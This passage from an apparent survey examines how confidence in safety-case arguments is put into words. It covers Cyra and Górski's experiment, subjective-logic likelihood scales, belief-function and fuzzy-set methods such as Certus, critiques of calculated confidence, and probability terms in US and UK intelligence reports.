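Cyra and Górski had no evidence that the words should be evenly spaced, so they ran an experiment to find better values. Their participants, 31 final-year master's students in information technology, attended a two-hour lecture on this kind of argument. Each student worked with one of three rules: alternative, complementary, or necessary and sufficient. The researchers left out the sufficient rule because it was so similar to the necessary and sufficient rule.

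Every student received five small arguments. For each argument, the researchers supplied ten randomly chosen sets of assessments for the premises or the separate arguments, and the student judged the conclusion on the triangle. Each student made 50 judgements in this way, then repeated ten of them as a check on consistency.

The researchers used 24 of the questionnaires: eight for the alternative rule, six for the necessary and sufficient rule and ten for the complementary rule. They excluded one student who had cheated on the repeated questions and others who had left questions unanswered. They also excluded students whose answers they considered unreasonable, such as accepting a conclusion with high confidence when its premises were "with high confidence rejectable". This last exclusion was defensible, but it removed some of the people who disagreed most with the rules.

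For each rule, the researchers then looked for the word values that brought the calculated conclusions closest to the students' answers. They fixed the end words at 0 and 1 and adjusted the values of the four inner confidence words and two inner decision words. The fitted values were unevenly spaced. The researchers show this in a graph for one rule but do not print the numbers. Because each rule has its own spacing, "high confidence" can stand for one number at one step of an argument and a different number at the next. All the calculations described earlier use even spacing, and the fitted values could change some of the resulting words.

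The results are root-mean-square differences, a kind of average that gives extra weight to large differences. The unit is one step between neighbouring words, so 1.00 is the distance from "high" to "very high", or from "tolerable" to "acceptable".

| Rule | Scale | Student's first answer against repeat | Student's answer against rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative | Confidence | 1.03 | 1.06 |
| Alternative | Decision | 0.64 | 0.80 |
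| Complementary | Confidence | 0.94 | 1.10 |
| Complementary | Decision | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Necessary and sufficient | Confidence | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Necessary and sufficient | Decision | 0.87 | 0.66 |

When students saw the same question twice, their two answers on the confidence scale typically differed by about one word. That is a reason not to read much into the difference between "high" and "very high".

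Cyra and Górski are too generous in concluding that the rules did as well as the data allowed. They reason that the rules differed from the students by about as much as the students differed from themselves. But the difference between two of a student's answers includes random error from both, whereas the difference between an answer and a rule includes error from only one. If the errors are independent and equally large, a perfect rule would differ from the students by the difference between their repeated answers divided by √2. For confidence under the alternative rule, that would be 0.73 of a word, but the actual difference was 1.06. Some of the gap may come from students disagreeing with each other, which no single rule could match. On the decision scale of the necessary and sufficient rule, the actual difference of 0.66 is close to the ideal 0.62.

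Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, call the results encouraging but note that Cyra and Górski mention no safeguard against fitting and testing the rules on the same data. They add that experienced assessors might reason differently from students, and that five small arguments per rule may not represent real safety cases. Their last and more serious objection is that people may generally judge such arguments wrongly, in which case a rule that agrees with them is wrong too. The "accuracy" that Cyra and Górski report is agreement with the students, and the arguments had no known right answers.

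The experiment also tested only people who produce assessments. Cyra and Górski wanted to communicate with people who would not study the argument, but they did not ask anyone to explain what "with high confidence tolerable" meant. A reader has to work out that "opposable" is less bad than "rejectable", and that "with low confidence rejectable" is milder than "for sure rejectable".

### Likelihood words and the base rate

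Jøsang's own verbal scales for opinions use likelihood in place of the decision. The 2016 tutorial lists nine likelihood categories: "absolutely not", "very unlikely", "unlikely", "somewhat unlikely", "chances about even", "somewhat likely", "likely", "very likely" and "absolutely". Its five confidence categories are "no", "low", "some", "high" and "total" confidence. Jøsang's earlier draft textbook, *Subjective Logic* (2013), used degrees of uncertainty for the second scale, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain". The draft leaves the number of categories and their exact ranges to each application, so the grid is a template with no single published key.

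The likelihood word depends on the projected probability,

P = b + a·u,

where *b* is belief, *u* is uncertainty and *a* is the base rate, the probability before any evidence. In Jøsang's example, belief is 0.4, disbelief 0.2, uncertainty 0.4 and the base rate 0.9, so P = 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.76. A lower base rate gives a lower probability from the same evidence. If the categories of each scale are evenly spaced, as Cyra and Górski's are, the words come out as follows:

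| Base rate | P | Jøsang's words | Cyra and Górski's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.76 | likely, some confidence | with high confidence tolerable |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | somewhat likely, some confidence | with high confidence tolerable |
| 0.2 | 0.48 | chances about even, some confidence | with high confidence tolerable |

Cyra and Górski's formulas have no base rate, so their words describe only the evidence. Two assessors who disagree about the base rate can therefore still agree on the assessment, but the words cannot be turned into a probability without a base rate. For example, "with very low confidence acceptable" corresponds to belief 0.2, disbelief 0 and uncertainty 0.8. If half of all such claims are true, the probability is 0.60, but if only one in a hundred is, the probability is 0.208. In the second case the claim is probably false, which a decision-maker who reads "acceptable"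 might not expect.

The confidence words also differ between scales. The same opinion, with an uncertainty of 0.4, is "high confidence" on a six-word scale and "some confidence" on a five-word scale, although both scales are evenly spaced.

The base rate also rules out some of the 45 combinations in Jøsang's grid. The projected probability must lie between *a·u* and 1 − (1 − *a*)*u*, however the evidence divides between belief and disbelief. With uncertainty at 0.75 and a base rate of 2/3, the probability is at least 0.5, so an event can't be both "unlikely" and very uncertain. With a base rate of 1/3, the minimum is 0.25 and the combination is possible. Jøsang gives the example of tuberculosis, which is rare. A doctor with little evidence can call a patient probably uninfected, with high uncertainty, but can't sensibly call the patient probably infected with high uncertainty, because a rare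 disease remains improbable when there is hardly any evidence.

The restriction helps an editor catch mistakes. If a report combines "likely" with "low confidence" for a rare event, either the assessor has more evidence than "low confidence" implies or "likely" is wrong. The check works only if the assessor states a base rate, and for a claim like "this new system is acceptably safe" it may be hard to decide which earlier systems to take the rate from.

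### Asking experts, and doing without numbers

A group in Toulouse that includes Rui Wang, Jérémie Guiochet, Yassir Idmessaoud and Didier Dubois has extended the Dempster–Shafer approach. In *Confidence Assessment Framework for Safety Arguments* (Wang, Guiochet and Motet, 2017), experts give a decision on each of the lowest-level claims and their confidence in that decision, as in Cyra and Górski's method. The researchers then convert these answers into belief functions. The group tried the framework in a preliminary survey of safety experts, who are a more relevant population than students.

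Assessors also need values for the links between claims. For example, an expert may have to judge how much a technique recommended by a standard contributes to the safety goal above it. *Modelling Confidence in Railway Safety Case* (Wang, Guiochet and colleagues, 2018) uses another survey of safety experts to estimate these values for arguments based on European railway standards. The survey makes the values less dependent on one developer's choices, but they are still expert opinions and can't establish that a technique prevents accidents.

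*Safety arguments and confidence quantification*, from LAAS, the group's laboratory, points out that several premises for the same statement may be complementary or redundant, and combines them differently in each case. *Confidence assessment in safety argument structure* (Idmessaoud, Dubois and Guiochet, 2024) expresses the relation between premises and conclusion as explicit logical statements, assigns uncertainty to each statement and derives the formula for the conclusion from them. A reviewer can then dispute the logic separately from the numbers. The paper also improves the procedure for turning experts' answers into numbers, as the group had done earlier in *Quantifying confidence of safety cases with belief functions*.

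The group has also questioned whether those numbers are justified. *A qualitative counterpart of belief functions with application to uncertainty propagation* describes the numerical information in such methods as "often a naive encoding of qualitative expert inputs". An expert who chooses "high" knows that it is above "low" and below "very high". Encoding "high" as 0.6 also assumes that the levels are equally spaced, which the expert has not claimed.

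Idmessaoud and colleagues therefore offer a purely qualitative alternative, based on qualitative capacities. A capacity grades each set of possibilities, and a set never gets a lower grade than any set it contains. Grades that are only ordered words can't be added or multiplied, but the lowest or highest can be taken. If a claim needs 20 premises, all with "very high" confidence, taking the lowest grade gives "very high", while multiplying 20 values of 0.8 gives about 0.01, or "lack of confidence".

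Ordered words avoid the false precision of numbers, but they can't easily represent how support or doubts build up. If a rule takes the higher of two grades, two independent arguments with "high" confidence still give only "high", and the gain from 0.6 to 0.84 is lost. Similarly, a rule that takes the lowest grade treats a claim with one weak premise the same as a claim with 20 equally weak ones.

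Other researchers have kept the numbers. The 2026 paper by Herd and colleagues proposes a compositional semantics for confidence in assurance arguments, in which the confidence in a whole argument follows from the confidence in its parts. It is also the source of the recipe for turning counts of evidence into the three amounts. This recipe gives the inputs a clearer origin than dragging a marker across a triangle does, because someone who disagrees can at least ask to see the results that were counted. For example, eight favourable results and no unfavourable ones give (0.8, 0, 0.2), which is "with very high confidence acceptable" on Cyra and Górski's scale.

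### Calculations that give implausible answers

Calculated confidence can determine whether a system goes into service. According to Nešić and colleagues (2021), the general idea behind methods for calculating confidence is that an assessor can treat a claim as true if the calculated belief in it exceeds a threshold. NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway examined twelve such methods, including Cyra and Górski's. They first tried to reproduce each method's published example, then altered it to see whether the result still made sense.

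They found counterexamples for nine of the twelve. Two of the other three had no published example that they could reproduce, and the third had one that was unsuitable for altering. They found little evidence that any of the methods would give trustworthy results in practice. Only two had been assessed empirically, one in Cyra and Górski's experiment and the other in a survey in which 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would lead to more accurate assessments.

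In one group of counterexamples, many strong premises hide a weak one, as can happen under the complementary rule in the Visual Assessment of Arguments. For example, a safety case might list 20 hazards. For each of the first 19, the assessor's belief that the developer has controlled it is 0.95, and the uncertainty is 0.05. The assessor is certain that the last hazard is not controlled. With equal weights and a certain warrant, belief in the claim that the system is safe is 19 × 0.95/20 = 0.9025 and disbelief is 0.05. Conf and Dec are both 0.95, so the system is rated "for sure acceptable".

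The developer should have labelled this step necessary and sufficient, because one uncontrolled hazard is enough to make the system unsafe. With that label, the same judgements give "for sure rejectable". Cyra and Górski could fairly reply that the first answer comes from misusing their method, but the developer chooses the label and usually wants the system approved. A reader who sees only the final words would not know which label the developer chose.

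The correct label also has an awkward consequence. If the last hazard is as well controlled as the others, belief in safety is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, so twenty premises that are all "for sure acceptable" give a claim that is only "with low confidence acceptable". Graydon and Holloway object to this sensitivity to the number of premises, but the fault here lies mainly in calling 0.95 "for sure". The multiplication is reasonable, because if each hazard has an independent one-in-20 chance of being uncontrolled, it is more likely than not that at least one is.

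Their other main objection is that the answer can depend on how the developer divides up the argument. If a claim has two subclaims, with confidence of 95% and 50%, the average is 72.5%. If the developer then divides the first subclaim into ten, each with 95% confidence, the average rises to (10 × 95% + 50%)/11 = 90.9%, although nobody has learned anything new about the system. If the remaining doubt is all uncertainty, the complementary rule with equal weights moves the claim from "very high confidence" to "for sure".

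With Cyra and Górski's weights, the average stays at 72.5% if the ten new subclaims share the weight of the one they replaced. However, the developer has to set those weights, and the formula also allows all subclaims to be weighted equally.

One bad answer does not show that a method is worse than the alternatives. An assessor without a formula can also overlook the weak premise among 20, and Cyra and Górski argue for calculating partly because research suggests that people handle complex, uncertain inference badly. Graydon and Holloway acknowledge that an imperfect method might still do better on average than the alternatives. Showing that it does would take controlled experiments or historical studies, which they say the people who propose the methods should provide.

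### Bloomfield and Rushby's reply

In December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby proposed their own method and answered the critique, agreeing with much of it. They previously multiplied confidence in subclaims but no longer recommend this for general use, partly because it makes confidence in the top claim of a large argument very low, whatever the argument's structure. They still find multiplication useful as a warning sign, and correct for some types of step.

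Bloomfield and Rushby also reject Dempster–Shafer theory for the main body of an argument. In their view, methods like Cyra and Górski's use one calculation to check the logic, weigh objections and measure the strength of what remains. Bloomfield and Rushby separate these tasks. Reviewers first look for objections and resolve them, then check that the subclaims together establish the claim, and only then assign probabilities.

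This order deals with the uncontrolled hazard. Reviewers could not accept the subclaim that the developer had controlled it, so they would send the argument back for correction before anyone calculated an average. Bloomfield and Rushby reply in the same way to Zhao and colleagues' counterexample, which involves another method. There, confidence that a list of hazards was complete fell from 85% to 0.01%, but confidence in the system's safety fell only from 89.5% to 86.4%. Bloomfield and Rushby would reject the argument at 0.01%. At 85%, their own method multiplies that figure by the 90% confidence in the other subclaims to give 76.5%.

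The reply is convincing for premises that are plainly false, but less so for doubtful ones. A reviewer has to decide whether a subclaim held with 70% confidence counts as true, and that decision determines whether the calculation goes ahead. The protection also depends on the review, so readers don't have it when the word was calculated by a method that doesn't include a review.

Bloomfield and Rushby call the example of the divided subclaim contrived. They say that an argument of this type should divide naturally, and that smaller subclaims would not all keep the original 95%. If a developer divided a test campaign into ten parts, each part would justify less confidence than the whole, so the result would not change drastically.

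The direction is right, but the arithmetic does not guarantee a stable result. To keep the average at 72.5%, confidence in each part would have to fall to about 75%. By the standard calculation for tests without failures, if a campaign gives 95% confidence in a failure rate, one a tenth as long gives only 26%. Averaging ten such parts with the 50% subclaim gives 28%. A developer could avoid the drop by treating the ten parts as repeated support for a single subclaim, but the final figure would then depend on the rule chosen for combining them.

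## Confidence words as fuzzy sets in the Certus language

Even when a calculation gives a stable figure, somebody has to decide whether it is high enough, and it is hard to justify accepting 0.93 but not 0.92. Diemert and Weber created Certus, a small programming language for assessing confidence in assurance cases, partly to avoid this problem. Its users express confidence in words such as "high", and each word stands for a range of numbers with gradual edges. Diemert and Weber also hope that people will be less likely to mistake a word for a probability of failure.

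### What practitioners think of confidence numbers

For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases and had an average of 16 years' experience in the field. Thirteen had a negative opinion of numerical methods and one a positive opinion. Two had no opinion because they had never heard of such methods, and three gave unclear answers.

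Some of the critics doubted that the calculations work at all. They argued that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number", because people who rightly trust numbers elsewhere in engineering may trust this one too. One participant imagined telling a regulator that confidence was 86% and then having to defend the mathematics. Another doubted that people who understand a piece of evidence well can turn that understanding into a number. Ten of the 19 said that numerical results are difficult to interpret, and nine said that different assessors reach different results.

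Only two participants had used a numerical method on a real system. One was the lone supporter, and the other's opinion was unclear. Eleven of the 13 critics knew about the methods but had never used them on a real system, so the interviews are better evidence of why engineers avoid these methods than of how well the methods work. The researchers recruited participants through their own professional networks, so the proportion of critics (13 out of 19) is not an estimate for the whole profession.

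All 19 participants gained confidence through review by colleagues or independent experts. Nine used checklists, often based on standards, and twelve looked for reasons why a claim might be false. One participant's organisation had been producing safety cases for some time, but found about 25 new problems the first time it looked for such reasons. Fourteen used their assessment results to communicate with other people, so they still needed a way to express how confident they were.

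### A set with gradual edges

Certus uses fuzzy sets, which the mathematician Lotfi Zadeh introduced in 1965. Unlike an ordinary set, a fuzzy set can contain a number partially. The set's membership function gives each number a grade from 0 (completely outside) to 1 (completely inside).

In Diemert and Weber's example, confidence from 0.6 to 0.8 fully counts as "high". Confidence between 0.5 and 0.6, or between 0.8 and 0.9, partly counts. If the edges are straight lines, the membership function for a confidence of *x* is:

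- 0 if *x* is 0.5 or less
- (*x* − 0.5)/0.1 if *x* is between 0.5 and 0.6
- 1 if *x* is from 0.6 to 0.8
- (0.9 − *x*)/0.1 if *x* is between 0.8 and 0.9
- 0 if *x* is 0.9 or more

| Confidence | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership in "high" | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

A membership grade is different from a probability. The 0.9 in the table means that 0.59 is a very good but not perfect example of "high" confidence. The 0 under 0.93 means that 0.93 is too large to count as "high", so an assessor with that much confidence would need a stronger word.

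### From evidence to a claim

Certus has seven standard words: "zero", "very low", "low", "medium", "high", "very high" and "certain". "Zero" and "certain" each contain a single number, 0 and 1, and the other five have gradual edges. Users can also draw their own sets.

An assessor assigns a word to each piece of evidence, as in `E1 is high`. For each claim, the user writes a rule that turns the words for the items below it into a word for the claim. The rule is a list of cases, and Certus applies the first one that matches. For example, a rule might give a claim the same word as its evidence, up to a maximum of "high". Diemert and Weber use that limit when code inspection is the only evidence for a claim about software, because inspection alone can't justify "very high" confidence. Such a rule replaces the numerical weights of other methods, and a reviewer can read and object to it.

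Rules often refer to "at least high" confidence, so Certus needs a way to rank fuzzy sets. It uses a formula by Ronald Yager:

F(A) = ∫₀¹ M(A_α) dα

Here A_α contains the numbers whose membership in the set A is at least α, and M is their mean. For "high", A_α runs from 0.5 + 0.1α to 0.9 − 0.1α. The mean is 0.7 for every α, so F is 0.7. If a user draws "very high" so that membership rises from 0 at 0.8 to 1 at 0.9 and stays there, A_α runs from 0.8 + 0.1α to 1. Its mean is 0.9 + 0.05α and F is 0.925, so "very high" ranks above "high". The ranking ignores how vague a set is, so a set containing only 0.7 would have the same F as "high".

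Certus has a ready-made rule called FUSE for claims that rest on several pieces of evidence. It scores the seven words from 0 for "zero" to 6 for "certain", averages the scores for the evidence and rounds down. If one piece of evidence is "medium" (3) and another is "very low" (1), the average is 2, so confidence in the claim is "low".

Certus can expand FUSE into a list of cases for a reviewer to inspect. With seven words, two pieces of evidence produce 49 combinations, which is a readable number, but five produce 16,807, so in practice a reviewer would have to check the scoring rule instead.

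FUSE can hide a weak premise, as averages did in the Visual Assessment of Arguments. If 19 of the 20 hazards in the earlier example score "very high" and the uncontrolled one scores "zero", the average is 95/20 = 4.75, and confidence in the system's safety is "high". A rule that takes the lowest word would give "zero". Certus allows both rules, so the user has to choose the right one.

The scores also treat the words as equally spaced, the assumption the Toulouse group criticised. The scores make little use of the fuzzy sets, since FUSE needs only each word's rank. Changing the boundaries of "high" would not change the result as long as the words stayed distinct and in the same order.

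### How doubts lower the result

A defeater is a recorded reason to doubt a claim, such as "unless the sensor fails in heavy rain" for a braking system. In Certus, the assessor also gives the defeater a confidence word, and "low" means the doubt is not very credible but can't be ruled out.

In the 2025 version of FUSE, defeaters have negative scores. If the evidence is "very high" (5) and the defeater is "low" (2), the average is (5 − 2)/2 = 1.5, which gives "very low" confidence in the claim. Taken literally, the rule also lowers confidence in a claim when people record doubts that they have fully answered. A defeater with "zero" confidence makes the average 5/2 = 2.5, or "low", but the claim would have stayed at "very high" if nobody had raised the doubt.

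Diemert's doctoral dissertation, *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2026), revises the scale and the rule. The scale now has nine words, scored from −4 to +4: "reject", "very opposed", "opposed", "skeptical", "uncertain", "low", "high", "very high" and "certain". The negative half describes claims that are probably false, so "low" now means weak belief that a claim is true. A reader who knows only the earlier scale, where "low" was below "medium", could easily misunderstand the new "low".

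The user also chooses one of three interpretations of defeaters. The table shows the revised FUSE rule applied to a claim with one piece of evidence and one defeater.

| Interpretation | Effect of a defeater | Evidence "very high", defeater "low" | Evidence "low", defeater fully rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliminative | A credible doubt counts against the claim, and a rejected doubt counts as support | low | high |
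| Deductive | A credible doubt counts against the claim, and a rejected doubt has no effect | high | low |
| Strict | Any doubt that is not fully rejected defeats the claim | reject | low |

In the third column, the eliminative rule reverses the sign of the defeater's score and averages, giving (3 − 1)/2 = 1, or "low". The deductive rule subtracts without averaging, giving 3 − 1 = 2, or "high". The same two judgements can therefore produce "low", "high" or "reject". Each interpretation is defensible, and the strict one may suit systems whose failure would be catastrophic. But a decision-maker who sees only the final word can't tell which interpretation the user chose.

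A worked example in the dissertation is about adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. The top claim is that the system does not reduce safety while disengaged. This claim rests on two others, that the system sends no braking or engine commands when disengaged and that it has no other way to affect the car.

A failure analysis of the hardware and an inspection of the software support the claim about commands. Diemert rates them "certain" and "very high", but the rules limit their support to "high" for the analysis and "low" for the inspection. FUSE then gives (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5, which rounds to "low". Nothing supports the second claim, that the system has no other way to affect the car, and there is a "low" defeater about unintended connections, so the rule for that claim gives "skeptical". The rule for the top claim takes the lower of the two claims' words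 unless the second claim is at least "high". The top claim is therefore rated "skeptical", which means it is more likely false than true.

Diemert also assessed a slightly more detailed version of the argument using probabilities. The two pieces of evidence had values of 0.6 and 0.8, and the defeater had 0.2. Confidence in the top claim was 0.67, which Diemert interprets as moderate belief that it is true. The Certus result was "skeptical", although the Certus example rates the evidence more favourably. One reason for the difference is that the probability method gives the unsupported claim a confidence of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, while the Certus rule allows it "uncertain" at best. An executive who received "skeptical" would probably ask for more work, and one who received "moderate belief" might not.

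### What gradual edges solve

Gradual edges remove the sudden change between neighbouring numbers. On the invented scale in the first section, 0.79 was "medium" and 0.80 was "high". On Diemert and Weber's scale, 0.59 belongs to "high" with a grade of 0.9 and 0.60 with a grade of 1, so a small difference in confidence makes only a small difference in membership. Assessors can also agree more easily. Diemert gives the example of two experts who would choose 0.62 and 0.71 but might accept the same word. Both numbers are fully "high" on the 2025 scale.

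The sudden change returns when someone has to decide whether to deploy a system, because it is either deployed or not. The method that accompanies Certus asks users to set a minimum level for deployment. Suppose the minimum is "high", and an assessor draws a set with the same shape as "high" but 0.01 lower. Its F is 0.69 instead of 0.70, so it fails. This can't happen if users keep to the standard words, but they still have to explain why "high" is enough and "medium" is not, which is much like explaining why 0.93 is enough and 0.92 is not. Having fewer possible minimums to argue over is a modest gain.

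The shape of each set is also the designer's choice. The 2025 paper gives "high" full membership from 0.6 to 0.8. One illustration in the dissertation uses 0.6 to 0.9, and the dissertation's final definition uses 0.5 to 0.8. The dissertation's scale runs from −1 (certainly false) to +1 (certainly true), with 0 for complete uncertainty. If a linear conversion is appropriate, 0.5 to 0.8 on that scale corresponds to probabilities of 0.75 to 0.90. Diemert offers no measurements that favour one shape over another. A reader who sees "high" without the graph will rely on their own idea of the word.

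### Measuring what people mean

Psychologists had studied probability words as fuzzy sets long before Certus. Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986), in *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms*, asked whether words such as "doubtful", "probable" and "likely" could be described by membership functions, which grade how well a word describes each probability, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (definitely). They estimated these functions in two experiments by having people compare pairs of probabilities.

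Rapoport, Wallsten and Cox (1987), in *Direct and Indirect Scaling of Membership Functions of Probability Phrases*, compared this procedure with a simpler one. The 20 participants, all graduate students, saw spinners on a computer screen, each divided into a red and a yellow sector. The size of the yellow sector showed the chance of landing on yellow, so participants didn't have to work with numbers. Each person judged five phrases, with six different chances per phrase.

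In the simpler procedure, participants saw one spinner and moved an arrow along a line to show how well a phrase described the chance of yellow. In the paired procedure, they saw two spinners and moved the arrow towards the one the phrase described better. Placing the arrow at one end meant the phrase fitted that spinner far better, and placing it in the middle meant the phrase fitted both equally well.

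The researchers converted each comparison into a score from −1 to 1 and averaged the scores for each spinner. Suppose someone judging "likely" strongly prefers a 90% spinner to a 50% one (a score of 1), slightly prefers 90% to 70% (0.2), and clearly prefers 70% to 50% (0.8). If each spinner's comparison with itself counts as 0, the averages are 0.4 for 90%, 0.2 for 70% and −0.6 for 50%. For this person, 70% is nearly as good an example of "likely" as 90%, and 50% is a poor one. Rescaling the averages so that the highest is 1 gives the membership function.

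Each person's results were consistent across two sessions, usually a day or two apart, with an average correlation of 0.86 for both procedures. About 90% of the functions also had a sensible shape, meaning they rose steadily, fell steadily, or rose to a single peak and then fell. The experiment can't show whether the meanings people give the words remain stable for months, or when the subject changes from spinners to reactors.

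Functions for the same phrase varied a lot between people. Twenty people judged either "probable" or "likely" with both procedures, which produced 40 functions. Seventeen kept rising up to a 95% chance, the highest tested, and 20 peaked and then fell. So for some people a 95% chance is an excellent example of "likely", while others think a lower chance fits better. Rapoport and colleagues therefore call it "meaningless" to average membership functions across people. An average could have a gentle peak that matches almost no one's function.

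This is a problem for any scale that defines "high" the same way for everybody. The 2025 version of Certus excludes 0.95 from "high" altogether, but a reader who uses "high" as some participants used "likely" would consider 0.95 a perfect example of it. The comparison is only suggestive, because "high confidence" and "likely" are different phrases and Certus also offers "very high". Still, it is a reason to publish the graphs along with the words. The percentages that Bodenberger and Thommes collected differed just as widely.

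The way researchers ask the question also affects the edges. In about half of the 100 cases, the simpler procedure gave higher grades than the paired one almost everywhere, making the phrase look vaguer. Rapoport and colleagues considered the paired results more accurate because they agreed somewhat better with a separate task in which participants ranked the spinners. Drawing a set by hand is closer to the simpler procedure, so a designer who does this may make the edges too wide.

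There is no reliable formula for "very" either. Zadeh suggested squaring the grades, so that a number with a grade of 0.5 in "high" would have 0.25 in "very high". A general version of this model fitted seven of the participants, and a model that shifts the whole function along the scale fitted none. Certus defines "very high" separately instead of using a formula, but the designer still has to decide where "very high" begins.

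A more philosophical objection is that an exact grade contradicts the idea of vagueness. If nobody knows exactly where "high" begins, it seems odd to say that 0.59 belongs to it with a grade of exactly 0.9. One could make the grade itself fuzzy, but then the grades of that second set would also have to be fuzzy, and so on without end. Rapoport and colleagues accept a practical answer from Norwich and Turksen. People's responses vary when they repeat a judgement, so the grade is an average of those responses, like other measurements in psychology. That answer works for measured grades, but the grades in Certus come from its designers.

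No study has yet tested the Certus words on readers in this way. Diemert examined how the calculations behave in deep and broad arguments, and applied the language in a larger case study. He acknowledges that user studies have not established whether the words reduce misinterpretation, whether practitioners find the rules understandable, or whether minimum levels expressed in words help people make decisions. One useful experiment would measure what engineers and executives mean by "high confidence" and compare the resulting membership functions with the one in Certus. Another would give some executives "0.93" and others "very high" for the same safety case, then ask both groups how likely they think the claim is to be false.

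## Probability words and confidence ratings in intelligence reports

Psychologists have compared, in experiments, what a word such as "likely" is supposed to mean in intelligence reports with what readers take it to mean. Intelligence analysts judge claims much as assessors of safety cases do, but the claims may concern the present ("this is a military airfield") or the future ("the government will fall this year"). Analysts in the United States and Britain now have two labels for an important judgement: a word for how probable the claim is, and a rating of how good the basis for that judgement is.

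### Sherman Kent and the "serious possibility"

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies issued an estimate that said there was a "serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year. A few days later, a State Department official asked Sherman Kent, a senior member of the CIA office responsible for the estimate, what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

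Kent (1964), in *Words of Estimative Probability*, describes putting the same question to the other board members. They had approved the sentence, but their answers put the chance of an attack anywhere from 20% to 80%. The sentence came from the office's 29th estimate, and Kent wondered whether the board had only seemed to agree on the earlier ones too.

Ten years later, a similar phrase reached President Kennedy. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff had reviewed the CIA's plan to land an army of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs, and reported that it had a "fair chance" of success. The general who led the review later said he had meant odds of about three to one against. Kennedy approved the landing, which failed within days. "A 25% chance" might not have stopped him, but it would have been harder to read as encouragement.

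Kent and a colleague, the lawyer Max Foster, tried to prevent such misunderstandings with a table. They first chose eleven phrases and attached odds to each, but the distinctions were finer than their evidence could support. They then started again from the numbers instead of the phrases, and kept only five grades between impossibility and certainty.

| Kent's term | Chance | Implied band |
|---|---|---|
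| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 | 2–12% |

The two halves of the table don't mirror each other. A 62% chance that an attack will happen falls between two bands, so the table has no word for it, but the equivalent 38% chance that it won't happen is "probably not". Kent also told readers that "unlikely", a synonym for "probably not", meant about one chance in four, although the table centres that grade on 30%. These mismatches are much smaller than the 60-point spread on Kent's own board.

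The table leaves out "possible". Kent reserved that word for events that were neither certain nor impossible but whose odds nobody could estimate, and he insisted that writers use it without modifiers. The phrase "serious possibility" broke this rule because it made a word for unknown odds into a vague statement of odds. The rule separates ignorance from a middling probability, as Jøsang did much later with the triple (0, 0, 1).

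Some of Kent's colleagues pinned the table to their walls, and others laughed at it. He took most seriously the opponents he called "poets", who thought he was giving language a bogus precision. He conceded their best point, that many readers are poets too and will miss a careful writer's exact meaning. He gave up hope of printing the table in every estimate. Senior officials also kept adding synonyms, such as "we believe" for "probable". Taken literally, "we believe it is likely" would then mean 75% of 75%, or 56%, which no writer intended.

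Wark's survey, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, was published beside Kent's article and supported Kent's worry. It collected ratings of 41 expressions. People broadly agreed about what "probable" and some of its equivalents meant but disagreed about many of the others. Staff in policy offices also tended to take the expressions to mean lower odds than intelligence analysts did, as the State Department had in 1951.

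### The American and British scales

The CIA never adopted Kent's table, but the US intelligence agencies now have an official one. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) published it in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). Analysts who express a probability must use one of two sets of terms, one built on "likely" and the other on "probable". British analysts use the Probability Yardstick. The current version is in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

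| US terms | US band | UK term | UK band (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance; remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely; improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to below 50% |
| Likely; probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
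| Very likely; highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to below 100% |

Neighbouring US bands meet at a shared number, so an analyst who settles on exactly 80% could write either "likely" or "very likely". The gaps of about five points between the British bands are deliberate. Defence Intelligence (2023), the part of the UK Ministry of Defence that developed the first version of the British scale, explains that a continuous scale would give a false impression of accuracy. Fleiner and Vennekens (2024) give a different reason in *Towards Effective Management of Verbal Probability Expressions Using a Co-Learning Approach*, saying that the gaps encourage an analyst to commit to one band.

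The gaps add up to 30 of the scale's 100 points, but an analyst who thinks in steps of five points will find a word for every step except 50%. An analyst who thinks a coup is as likely as not therefore has to choose a term for a higher or lower probability. The gaps also don't remove the problem of cut-points, because an analyst whose best judgement is 77% still has to choose between "likely" and "highly likely", and the choice may matter to the reader.

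"Realistic possibility" is also the sort of phrase Kent wanted to ban. The yardstick gives it a probability range, which "serious possibility" never had, but readers who don't know the range can rely only on the ordinary meaning of the words.

Reports are harder to interpret when allies share them, because allies use the same words for different probabilities. NATO's five-term scale, reproduced in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021), defines "highly likely" as more than 90%. Britain defines it as 80% to 90%, so the two bands don't overlap. The bands for "highly unlikely" don't overlap either, since it means below 10% to NATO and 10% to 20% in Britain.

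### Rating the basis of a judgement

The second label, a confidence rating of high, moderate or low, is meant to show how much evidence supports a probability. An analyst might put the chance of a coup at 60% after years of good reporting from inside the army, or after hearing one rumour. "Confidence" here describes the basis for the judgement, not the degree of belief in the claim.

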